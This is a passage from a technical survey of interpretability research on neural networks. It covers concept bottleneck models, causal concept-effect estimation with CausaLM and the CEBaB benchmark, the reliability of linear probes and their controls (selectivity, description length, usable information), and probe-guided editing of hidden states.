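The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. On x-rays, the best versions had a slightly lower error than a standard network (0.418 against 0.441 on a four-level scale). In identifying 200 bird species from 112 attributes, the best version misclassified 19.9% of photos, compared with 17.5% for the standard network. Koh and colleagues also trained linear probes to find the bird attributes in the standard network. The probes had an average error of 9.3%, compared with 3.1% to 3.4% for the bottleneck models. A network can evidently perform a task well without encoding the experts' concepts in a form that a linear probe can decode accurately.

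However, someone has to label every concept in the training data. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes versions that avoid this by taking labels from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but those labels may not reflect what a particular image contains. The concept values are also usually graded scores, which can carry extra information about the answer, a problem called leakage. Remedies include training the two halves of the network separately and restricting each concept to yes or no. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. If so, changing the "bone spur" value may not show what the network would do without a bone spur.

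Koh and colleagues tested their approach only on images. It also requires training a network with the concepts built in, so it cannot explain an existing language model.

### CausaLM and the effect of a concept in text

For text, researchers wanted to measure how much a concept changes a classifier's predictions. Comparing texts that contain the concept with texts that do not is unreliable, because concepts occur together. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that judges the sentiment of political articles. Writers may choose different adjectives for different politicians, so a difference in predictions could come from the adjectives or from the politician. The politician is then a *confounder*, a variable that affects both the adjectives and the prediction. The ideal comparison is with a counterfactual text, one that differs only in the concept being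 measured. It is easy to delete adjectives but hard to change the politician while keeping everything else the same.

CausaLM changes the representation instead of the text. It continues BERT's original training, which consists of predicting hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another, and adds two classifiers. One predicts the concept that BERT should forget, and the other predicts a control concept that it should retain. The quantity that training minimises over BERT's weights is

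L = L(hidden words) + L(next sentence) + L(control concept) − λ L(concept to forget)

Each L is a prediction error, and λ sets the strength of the forgetting. The minus sign makes this form of concept erasure adversarial. The classifier learns to predict the unwanted concept, while BERT's weights change to make the classifier fail.

Feder and colleagues then train one sentiment classifier on the original BERT and another on the altered one, and compare their outputs on the same texts. If the first assigns three classes probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the second assigns (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the estimated effect for that text is the sum of the absolute differences, 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. The final estimate is the average over all test texts.

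To check these estimates, they deleted the adjectives from reviews and swapped names and pronouns in template sentences about people's moods. They also varied how strongly each concept correlated with the correct answer in the training data.

| Concept and correlation | True effect | CausaLM | Texts with and without the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives, original data | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 |
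| Adjectives, strong | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 |
| Gender, almost none | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 |
| Gender, strong | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 |
| Race, almost none | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 |
| Race, strong | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 |

CausaLM's estimates were much closer to the true effects than those of the simple comparison, with errors always below 0.04. Such errors are still large for small effects, and one estimate for race was three times the true value. Feder and colleagues also tested iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains linear classifiers and removes the directions they use. INLP greatly overestimated the effects, giving 0.313 for gender when the true value was 0.086, possibly because it does not protect the control concept.

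These conditions are favourable because a program can delete an adjective or swap a name. CausaLM also compares two separately trained systems, so its estimate describes the original classifier only if the extra training changed nothing else that affects the predictions.

### CEBaB and human-written counterfactuals

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) created a harder test, *CEBaB*. They began with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite each one to change what it said about a single aspect, either food, service, ambiance or noise. For example, praise for the lobster might become a complaint, while the remarks about the waiter stayed the same. A text could treat each aspect positively, negatively or not at all. Five people gave each of the resulting 15,089 texts an overall rating from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, most of the people who checked the text agreed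 that the aspect had changed as intended.

The true effect of a concept on a classifier is the classifier's output for the edited review minus its output for the original. Changing the food from bad to good raised human ratings by an average of 1.84 stars and a BERT classifier's predictions by 1.90. An explanation method must predict this effect for each pair of reviews without access to the edited text. Abraham and colleagues scored the direction of the predicted effect by cosine distance, which is 0 when the predicted and true effects point the same way and 1 when they are unrelated, and scored its size separately. Their baseline looked for another original review with the same combination of aspects as the edited one and used it in that review's place.

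| Method (lower is better) | Direction, BERT | Direction, GPT-2 | Size, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Baseline: a similar real review | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Regression on the four aspects | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Difference between group averages | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

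None of the methods that examine the model's internals consistently beat the baseline. INLP matched the baseline in predicting the direction of effects on BERT but did no better than chance on GPT-2. CausaLM predicted the size of effects no better than random guessing, so its accuracy on deleted adjectives and swapped names did not carry over to realistic edits. Feder was an author of both studies.

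Abraham and colleagues trained TCAV's vectors to separate reviews that mention an aspect from reviews that do not, so the vector for food represents whether a review discusses food, not whether it praises the food. They also did not include the direction of the change in the method's input. TCAV therefore had to give the same answer whether an aspect changed from bad to good or from good to bad, although the correct answers differ. CausaLM and INLP were similarly limited, because they can only estimate the effect of removing a concept. The benchmark therefore shows that TCAV in this form cannot predict the effects of edits, but it does not show that the model is insensitive to the directions TCAV finds.

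*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) responded by training a proxy model to imitate the original classifier on both real texts and approximate counterfactuals. According to the paper, this yields robust explanations, but the method requires the kind of edited or matched text that CausaLM was meant to make unnecessary.

### Whether accurate vectors match their concepts

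Both TCAV and linear probing assume that an accurate classifier has found the right direction. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier, with 148 kinds of object. They trained each probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. The layer they probed has far more dimensions than there were training images, so a linear boundary could separate the training sets perfectly for every concept. Many different directions can do this, and a direction meant to detect horses may detect grass instead.

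For each concept, they collected images that the first probe had wrongly labelled as containing the object. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other images without the object. Although none of its training images contained the object, the second probe identified the object in new images with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first. The directions of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

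Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a probe's accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the object. Their evidence is suggestive, but the similarity between the two probes is partly a result of the experiment's design. They used the first probe to select the second's training images, so these images already lay along the first probe's direction. Some may also have contained something that truly resembles the concept, such as a donkey in place of a horse.

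A more direct test replaced the background of each test image with a random one. In a separate set of runs, the accuracy of standard probes fell from 83% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Probes trained to match the outline of the object, with the same weights at every position in the image, fell only from 73% to 61%. They were the least accurate type of probe on ordinary images but the most accurate on altered ones. The unusual backgrounds may also have disturbed the network's own representation of the object, so the drop is not necessarily due entirely to the probes.

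Moving along the standard vector for "dog" raised the model's scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, by the TCAV measure, compared with roughly 50% for most other classes, so the vector did carry some information about dogs. The standard vectors appear to mix the concept with its usual surroundings. These figures apply only to one vision model, and outlines and backgrounds have no exact equivalent in text. But a probe for plural subjects could also rely on accompanying words, and high accuracy on similar sentences would not rule this out.

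### Completeness of concept explanations

Even if each vector matches its concept, the set may leave out most of what determines a prediction. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) uses one notation to describe TCAV, bottleneck models and methods that discover concepts without labels. Its guarantees apply to methods that have both an encoder, which turns a hidden state into concept values, and a decoder, which rebuilds the hidden state from those values. A single TCAV vector has no decoder, so the guarantees do not cover it.

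They define three errors, each an average over inputs:

- **Reconstruction error** is the distance between the original hidden state and the rebuilt one.
- **Fidelity error** is the change in the model's output when the rebuilt state replaces the original.
- **Model completeness error** is the error that remains when the best possible function predicts the model's output from the concept values.

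If L is the most by which the remaining layers can magnify a change in the hidden state, then

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The first inequality holds because decoding the concepts and running the model's remaining layers is one way to predict the output, and the best way has at most the same error. The second follows from the definition of L. With L = 3 and a reconstruction error of 0.1, the other two errors are at most 0.3.

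The two smaller errors correspond to the distinction between encoded and used information. Completeness can be measured with any function that recovers the output, much as a probe may recover a property in a way the model never does. Measuring fidelity is closer to testing use, because it involves putting the rebuilt state into the model and measuring the result.

Kůr and colleagues also examine whether the contributions of individual concepts add up to the prediction. Suppose the score is 1 + 2a + 3b, where the concepts have values a = 2 and b = 1. Removing a lowers the score by 4 and removing b lowers it by 3, and with the constant 1 these contributions add up to the score of 8. Adding a term ab raises the score to 10. Removing a now lowers it by 6 and removing b lowers it by 5, so the total is 1 + 6 + 5 = 12 instead of 10, because each removal also removes the ab term. If the decoder and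 the layers after it are linear apart from constants, the contributions are guaranteed to add up to the score of the rebuilt state. Their sum then differs from the original score only by the fidelity error.

The theorems apply to any network that meets their conditions, but the experiments used only ResNet-50. All the bounds held, though they were often loose. The actual fidelity error was between about a tenth and a quarter of its bound. With a non-linear decoder, the bound on the error in the contributions was hundreds to thousands of times the actual error.

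None of this shows that the concepts mean anything to a person, which Kůr and colleagues say must be evaluated separately. For example, if each neuron in a layer counts as one concept, the decoder can rebuild the hidden state exactly and all three errors are zero, but the explanation is no easier to understand than the network.

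## What a high probe score shows, from 2018

### Untrained networks as a baseline

A probe can score well on a network that has learned nothing. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) trained classifiers on recurrent networks with random weights, following reservoir computing, in which the random network stays fixed and only the classifier learns. Such a network still computes a different vector for each word, and that vector includes some information about the neighbouring words. With enough labelled examples, a classifier can learn to decode it. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe likewise did fairly well on an untrained LSTM layer.

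Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, compared ELMo with a version that kept its trained word vectors but had random weights in every layer above them. They trained the same kind of probe on both, and on the word vectors alone:

| Property | Word vectors only (%) | Random layer 1 (%) | Trained layer 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
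| Type of grammatical link between two words | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| Type of phrase | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 |

A probe for parts of speech is 6.5 percentage points more accurate on the trained layer than on the word vectors, but a random layer provides 4.4 of those points. For phrase types, the random layer provides only 1.7 of the 10.5 points gained. An accuracy of 95% therefore means little without an untrained network's score on the same property.

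Belinkov lists other points of comparison. Lower baselines include always guessing the most frequent label and probing static word embeddings. Upper bounds, or skylines, include human accuracy, the best published system, and a model trained to predict the property directly from the text. A probe score of 88% is impressive if the random network reaches 60% and the best system 90%, but not if these figures are 86% and 99%. Such comparisons show how much the language model's training contributed to the score, but not whether the probe extracted the property from the hidden states or inferred it from the identity of the words.

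### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. A control task uses the same words and set of labels as the real task, but gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same in every sentence. For example, "keys" might always be labelled *adverb*. Because knowledge of grammar doesn't help, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Its best possible score is therefore the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

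Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang calculated it for probes that assigned 45 part-of-speech tags to words from the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

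The three probes are almost equally accurate because there are two ways to tag words well. A probe can detect something that the hidden states of nouns have in common, or it can memorise which words are usually nouns. The linear probe has one direction for each tag, with 1,024 weights per direction to match the size of ELMo's hidden states. That gives it about 46,000 weights, and it does poorly when similar words have unrelated labels. The probe with 1,000 hidden units has more than a million weights and can memorise most of the random labels. Its 97.3% on the real task could come from memorisation, but its low selectivity doesn't show that it did.

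Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most common way to restrain probes at the time, but it rarely improved selectivity. A very small hidden layer or fewer training sentences worked better for parts of speech. Restraining a probe can also lower its accuracy. When probes had to find the word that each word attaches to in a dependency tree, one with a hidden layer scored 92.3% with a selectivity of −0.7, while a simpler one scored 89.0% with a selectivity of 6.6. The larger probe may have found structure that the simpler one could not represent, or it may have memorised more.

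Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes tagged parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Each word's identity is probably easier to read from the first layer, which helps with both tagging and the control task.

Control tasks have two weaknesses. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to design one for a whole sentence. They also rely on the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.5% on a part-of-speech control task, which made it look like the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The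 paper suggests that representations may themselves contain information about the control task, which is plausible because the label depends on the word and hidden states usually encode the word.

### The argument for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. If probing means estimating the mutual information between a property T and a representation R, they argued, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train. Let H(T) be the uncertainty about the property and H(T | R) the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Then

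I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy of the probe

The cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. It is never lower than H(T | R), so an imperfect probe can only underestimate the information. If half the subjects in a dataset are plural, H(T) is one bit, and a linear probe with a cross-entropy of 0.4 bits shows that the hidden states contain at least 0.6 bits about number. If a larger probe reaches 0.1 bits, they contain at least 0.9 bits, so the linear probe's estimate was too low.

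Their next step undermines the whole exercise. A model computes its hidden states from the sentence and nothing else, and processing cannot add information. This rule is called the data-processing inequality, and it means that hidden states cannot hold more information about grammar than the sentence S:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R)

The two sides are equal if every word in every sentence gets a different vector, because one could then, in principle, look up the sentence from the vector. This condition is easy to meet, since two sentences will almost never produce exactly the same long list of numbers. So the amount of information is known before anyone trains a probe. A perfect probe would measure how well a sentence determines its grammar, which is a fact about the language, not about BERT. The same reasoning applies to a random network whose vectors are all different, which explains why it is so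 hard to beat an untrained network's score when the probe is strong.

Pimentel and colleagues also objected to penalising memorisation, because knowing a language includes having memorised its words. In place of control tasks they proposed control functions, which alter the representation and leave the labels alone. For example, a control function c can replace each hidden state with a static embedding of the word, which removes the context. The gain is the information lost in this step:

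gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

They estimated the gain from using a multilingual version of BERT instead of fastText, a static embedding, in eleven languages. In English, the part of speech of a word has an uncertainty of 3.61 bits. Their probes reduced it to 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages. In Turkish the estimated gain was −0.13 bits, which is impossible for perfect probes. With limited training data, the information in BERT's vectors was evidently harder for the probes to use. For the types of grammatical links, BERT did better in every language, but by 12% at most.

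The mathematics is sound, but it gives a stronger reason to reject mutual information as a measure than to use large probes. An encrypted sentence contains as much information about its grammar as the original, but that information is harder to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction may be what interests researchers, and urge others to define it.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's original question. They wrote the loss of a probe as

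cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + misfit of the probe

where the misfit is the divergence between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. A low loss can thus result from an informative representation or from a probe that fits well. They then showed that control tasks and control functions, if both use cross-entropy, have nearly the same error as estimates of information. In each case it is the probe's misfit on the real task minus its misfit on the control, apart from terms that they treat as constant.

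The experiments support this equivalence less well than Zhu and Rudzicz suggest. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Zhu and Rudzicz call this strong agreement because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion correlated no better (0.06 to 0.18). All these correlations are low, so a probe that ranks high on one criterion may rank low on the other. The derivation also assumes that control labels are independent of the hidden states, but Hewitt and Liang's probes predicted between 71% and 93% of those labels.

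### Minimum description length

Voita and Titov proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can extract information from hidden states. In their setup, Alice has a set of hidden states with their labels, and Bob has only the hidden states. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible, and the number of bits is the description length of the labels. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the hidden states, a probe can learn it from a few examples and predict most of the other labels, so Alice has little left to send.

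In the *online code*, Alice sends the labels in blocks. Neither of them has a trained probe at the start, so she sends the first t₁ labels without compression, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block. They retrain it after every block. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | hidden states in block i + 1)

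where pᵢ is the probe trained on blocks 1 to i. A label to which the probe gives probability 1 costs nothing, and one to which it gives probability ½ costs one bit.

Take eight phrases with singular or plural subjects, sent in blocks of two, two and four. Suppose that the probe gives these probabilities to each correct label:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1, two labels without a probe | 2 bits | 2 bits |
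| Block 2, two labels | probability 0.8: 0.64 bits | probability 0.5: 2 bits |
| Block 3, four labels | probability 0.95: 0.30 bits | probability 0.8: 1.29 bits |
| Total | 2.94 bits | 5.29 bits |

Without compression, the labels would take eight bits. After training on all eight phrases, probes on both layers might classify new phrases equally well, but the probe on layer B needs more examples to reach that accuracy. Voita and Titov also used a *variational code*, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights as well as its errors. It gave similar results.

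They repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Online code, real tags (kilobits) | Online code, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

In layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. A random tag depends only on the word, while the real tag of a word such as "love" depends on its context, which layer 0 lacks. The code for the random tags was still much longer, because the probe must learn them word by word. The variational method, which removes unneeded units, left 33 to 75 units in each hidden layer for real tags and 137 to 481 for random ones. Description length also separates trained from untrained networks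 more clearly than accuracy does. In the comparison with a randomised ELMo, accuracy on parts of speech differed by only 2.1 points, but the online code was 294 kilobits for the random layer and 192 for the trained one.

Description length and selectivity rank the layers differently. Selectivity is higher for layer 2, because random labels are harder to memorise there, while the code for the real tags is shorter in layer 1. Neither ranking is wrong, since only selectivity penalises a layer that makes words easy to identify.

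Voita and Titov found that accuracy could rank layers 1 and 2 differently depending on the random seed, whereas the two layers' code lengths remained clearly different. Code lengths also differed between real and random tags in all ten probe settings they tried. However, all ten probes were networks with one or two hidden layers, and code length still depends on the kind of probe and how it learns.

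### Trade-offs and usable information

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) agreed that a probe's complexity matters but rejected combining it with accuracy in one fixed formula. They pointed out that the variational code depends on assumptions about which weights are likely, and that a researcher could choose these assumptions to favour a particular probe.

They showed that pursuing only accuracy or only simplicity in a probe leads to absurd results. A researcher who only maximises accuracy is just building the best possible tagger. One who insists on the simplest probe will prefer one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the position reserved for the word and zeros elsewhere. This is because a very simple probe can use little more than the word's identity, which one-hot vectors make as plain as possible. By this standard, one-hot or random vectors almost always appeared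 to contain more grammar than BERT's vectors.

Their alternative is to train many probes and keep those for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Suppose one probe reaches 90% at a complexity of 10, another 95% at 40, and another 93% at 60. They would discard the 93% probe because the 95% probe is both simpler and more accurate. The remaining probes form a curve called the Pareto frontier, which researchers can compare across representations. To measure complexity without assumptions about weights, Pimentel and colleagues shuffled the labels and recorded how well each kind of probe could memorise them.

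Even on these curves, fastText sometimes did better than BERT at labelling parts of speech and grammatical links. BERT's clear advantage came when probes had to produce a full dependency tree. Part-of-speech tagging, the usual test case in this debate, is therefore a poor test of what context adds, because the word alone is usually enough to determine its tag.

Another answer to the information argument changes the definition of information. Xu and colleagues, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), count only the information that a specified family of predictors, V, can use. For a representation R and a property T, this is

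I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

where the two terms are the lowest cross-entropies that any predictor in V can reach without and with the representation. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the case where V contains only linear predictors. A representation that encodes a property in a highly non-linear form may then contain much information about it in total, but little that is usable.

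Processing can increase the information that a linear probe can use, even though it can't increase the mutual information. Suppose that one coordinate of a hidden state is 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular, and that another does the same for the nearest noun. The probe must predict whether the two nouns differ in number, as they do in "The keys to the cabinet". If all four combinations are equally common, the two coordinates determine the answer, so the mutual information is one bit. But a linear probe can do no better than give each answer a probability of ½, so the linearly usable information is zero. If a later layer computes whether the nouns differ and stores the result in its own coordinate, the usable information rises to one bit, while the mutual information stays the same.

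Ease of extraction is more useful for comparing layers and models, but it always depends on the probe. Usable information makes this explicit by specifying the set of allowed probes, V, which the researcher chooses. It doesn't follow all the rules of ordinary information, because the uncertainty about two variables generally can't be split into a sum of separate terms. The question of how powerful a method to allow later came up again for causal methods that learn which part of a hidden state to change.

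### Properties that training did not require

All these measures concern how well a probe can recover a property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) asked whether recovery indicates that the network needed the property for its task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They selected pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense from a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs. Tense never varied in this *control dataset*, so it could not help a network trained on these pairs. They built one similar dataset with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects, and trained comparison networks on equally large samples of ordinary pairs.

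They then probed the networks on sentences in which the property did vary. The words that indicated the property differed between the probe's training and test sentences, so the probe could not rely on memorising them. The results below are for a bidirectional LSTM that averages its hidden states over the sentence. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Varied in training (%) | Constant in training (%) | Varied, random initial word vectors (%) | Constant, random initial word vectors (%) |
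|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Probes recovered a property almost as accurately when the networks' training task didn't require it as when it did. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with, since probe accuracy fell sharply when those vectors were initialized randomly. Even then, probes recovered the unneeded property better than chance.

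Ravichander and colleagues used artificial strings to rule out any influence from pretrained word vectors or natural language. The network had to judge whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c at a random place in half the strings. The c had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. The probe did worse on smaller networks, which suggests that a network with spare capacity encodes some information that its task doesn't require.

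Neither using the property nor discarding it would have improved these networks' performance. The experiments therefore show that high probe accuracy cannot establish that a network needs a property, which has to be tested by intervening on the hidden states. Grammatical number does help a language model predict verbs, however, so the experiments do not show that the number information in BERT or GPT-2 is unused.

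### Probes without trained parameters

Some researchers responded to the debate over probe complexity by doing without a trained classifier, and Belinkov describes several such methods. One approach takes the attention weights between pairs of words, or the distances between their vectors, and uses a standard algorithm to build a syntax tree from them. Another, representational similarity analysis, tests whether linguistically similar words or sentences also have similar representations. These methods train no weights that could memorise the answers, although the tree-building algorithm adds some complexity of its own.

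*DIRECTPROBE* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) clustered labelled hidden states to examine their geometry. The method was partly a response to the instability of trained probes. On one task involving the meanings of prepositions, accuracy varied by as much as 8% between training runs of the same classifier. The algorithm starts with each example as its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the two closest clusters with the same label, unless the region spanned by the merged cluster would overlap with a cluster that has a different label. It stops when no more clusters can be merged.

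If the algorithm ends with one cluster for each label, linear boundaries can separate the labels. When the labels were 17 parts of speech, the algorithm found exactly 17 clusters in two sizes of BERT, in ELMo and in the smaller version of RoBERTa. In the larger RoBERTa it found 1,487, but a linear classifier could fit 99.97% of the training examples from that model, so a few examples that are hard to separate can apparently inflate the count. The number of clusters is therefore better for testing whether linear separation is possible than for measuring how far a representation falls short of it.

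### Datasets and properties chosen in advance

A probe's score also depends on two finite datasets, the model's training data and the probing dataset, and Belinkov observes that researchers have not studied their effects widely. Models usually differ in training data as well as design, so a higher score for one model may not be due to its architecture. Ideally, researchers would train different architectures on the same data and the same architecture on different data. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues took the second approach and found that models need less text to encode syntax and meaning than to encode common-sense knowledge. The size and composition of the probing dataset also affect the score, but few studies vary them.

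A researcher must also name the property before training a probe. This restricts most work to properties with labelled data, often only in English, and to categories that linguists already expect to matter. A model might group words in ways that no annotation scheme includes, and a standard probe would miss those groups. In 2020, Michael, Botha and Tenney tried to relax this requirement with a probe that learned its own subcategories while predicting a broader property, which still had to be labelled. Some of these subcategories matched familiar distinctions, such as whether a word refers to a person, and others did not appear in common datasets.

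### Controls in studies from 2025 and 2026

Belinkov recommends control tasks for properties of words and control datasets for properties of sentences, along with upper and lower bounds. Researchers who want to know how easily a property can be extracted should also measure the probe's complexity. Selectivity remains a common control in recent work. Barez and colleagues present it as the baseline for probe scores and treat high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the original method to part-of-speech data, assigning each distinct word a random tag.

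Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) define a concept's decodability as its selectivity in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They trained linear probes for 12 concepts at 19 points in the training of two Pythia language models, with a control task for each concept and three random seeds. Some concepts are statistics about sequences of two or three tokens, such as how predictable the last token is. For these, the control task assigns a random value to each distinct sequence instead of to each word.

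Wang and colleagues also measured how sensitive the model's prediction error was to the directions each probe used. They compared these directions with a random subspace of the same size, then subtracted the result for the control probe. For 11 of 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 of 12 in the larger, this sensitivity reached its first peak before decodability rose most steeply. Without the controls, part of the signal could have reflected the model's changing ability to identify individual tokens.

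Other studies adapt the control to a different shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies probes to hidden states from a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The probes predict whether transplanting a state into another run will succeed. Transplants from early positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that position no longer helps to tell success from failure.

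In the study, a probe's score is how often it ranks a successful state above an unsuccessful one. At the layers in the main analysis, all 50 probes scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 in the Llama model tested and 0.26 in the Qwen model. Position alone therefore cannot explain the results, although the probes could still rely on another feature that differs between successful and unsuccessful states.

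## Editing representations with probes to test use, from 2018

Control tasks and untrained baselines make it more certain that a probe finds a property in the hidden states, but they cannot show that the model uses that property. From 2018, researchers also used probes to edit hidden states and test this. A trained probe gives a direction that separates one value of a property from another, and researchers can change a hidden state along that direction to alter or remove the property. If the output then changes in the expected way, the model uses what the probe found.

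### Correcting the number of a subject

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) made such an edit in an LSTM with two layers of 650 units. They first trained probes to predict, from the network's state after each word, whether the main verb would be singular or plural. The probe on the second layer's memory cell, which stores information over longer stretches, did best. It was right 91% of the time in sentences where the LSTM preferred the correct verb, and 65% in sentences where the LSTM preferred the wrong one. Using separate probes for each position, they found that the two groups of sentences already differed at the subject, before any attractor. After the attractor, accuracy in the second group fell below chance.

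They therefore intervened at the subject. The LSTM read the sentence up to that word, and a probe predicted the number of the verb from its state. From the probe's error E, they computed the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the state increases the error fastest. They then moved the state the opposite way:

new state = old state − 0.5 × ∇E

They corrected the hidden state and the memory cell in both layers, then ran the LSTM on the rest of the sentence as usual. The probes remained more accurate over the following words, so the network carried the correction forward.

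The test set had 41 sentences with at least three words between subject and verb, and 369 variants in which random words of the same grammatical type replaced the content words. Editing raised the LSTM's accuracy from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the variants. Its general word predictions hardly changed. Before the edit, after "An official estimate issued in 2003", the LSTM gave the wrong verb, "suggest", a slightly higher log probability than "suggests" (−5.70 against −5.75). The edit lowered the value for "suggest" to −6.44 and raised the value for "suggests" to −5.69, while the values for the words in between moved by less than 0.03.

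Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that their probes had found features the LSTM uses. The samples are small, and the percentages correspond to three more correct answers among the 41 original sentences and 18 more among the 369 variants. The edit relies on the correct label, so the gain does not measure what the LSTM could do unaided. It does show that editing the representations to change the number the probe reads can shift the LSTM's choice of verb to match.

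### Choosing between two readings of a sentence

In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) extended the gradient edit from a single label to a whole syntax tree. They used sentences with two valid readings, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word is "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog fall, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause.

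For each reading, they adjusted BERT's hidden states at one layer by gradient descent until a structural probe predicted the tree for that reading, keeping the probe's weights fixed. They called the result a *counterfactual embedding* because it represents what the hidden states would have been if the sentence had that structure. They then put it back into BERT and ran the remaining layers. They trained Hewitt and Manning's linear probes for tree distance and tree depth, as well as distance probes with two and three layers.

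In a BERT model trained to fill in missing words, edits with the three-layer distance probe worked as predicted. Editing any of layers 6 to 14, or certain other layers, toward the tree for the "were" reading made plural verbs significantly more probable. Edits with the depth probe had no consistent effect, although it also predicted trees well. Tucker and colleagues repeated the test on a BERT model that had been further trained to answer questions. The probes were also accurate on this model, and the edited states produced the intended trees, but the answers depended more on which layer was edited than on which tree was chosen. Tucker and colleagues say this suggests, but does not prove, that the question-answering model does not use the syntax the probes detect.

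Gradient descent might also find a change that only fools the probe, just as tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. Tucker and colleagues reply that they looked for changes that affect the probe and the model together, and that both readings of the sentence are valid. An edit that only fooled the probe would not be expected to make "were" more likely for one tree and "was" more likely for the other.

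### Iterative nullspace projection

A different kind of edit removes a property instead of changing its value. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed iterative nullspace projection (INLP) mainly to remove gender from the vectors that classifiers use. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states.
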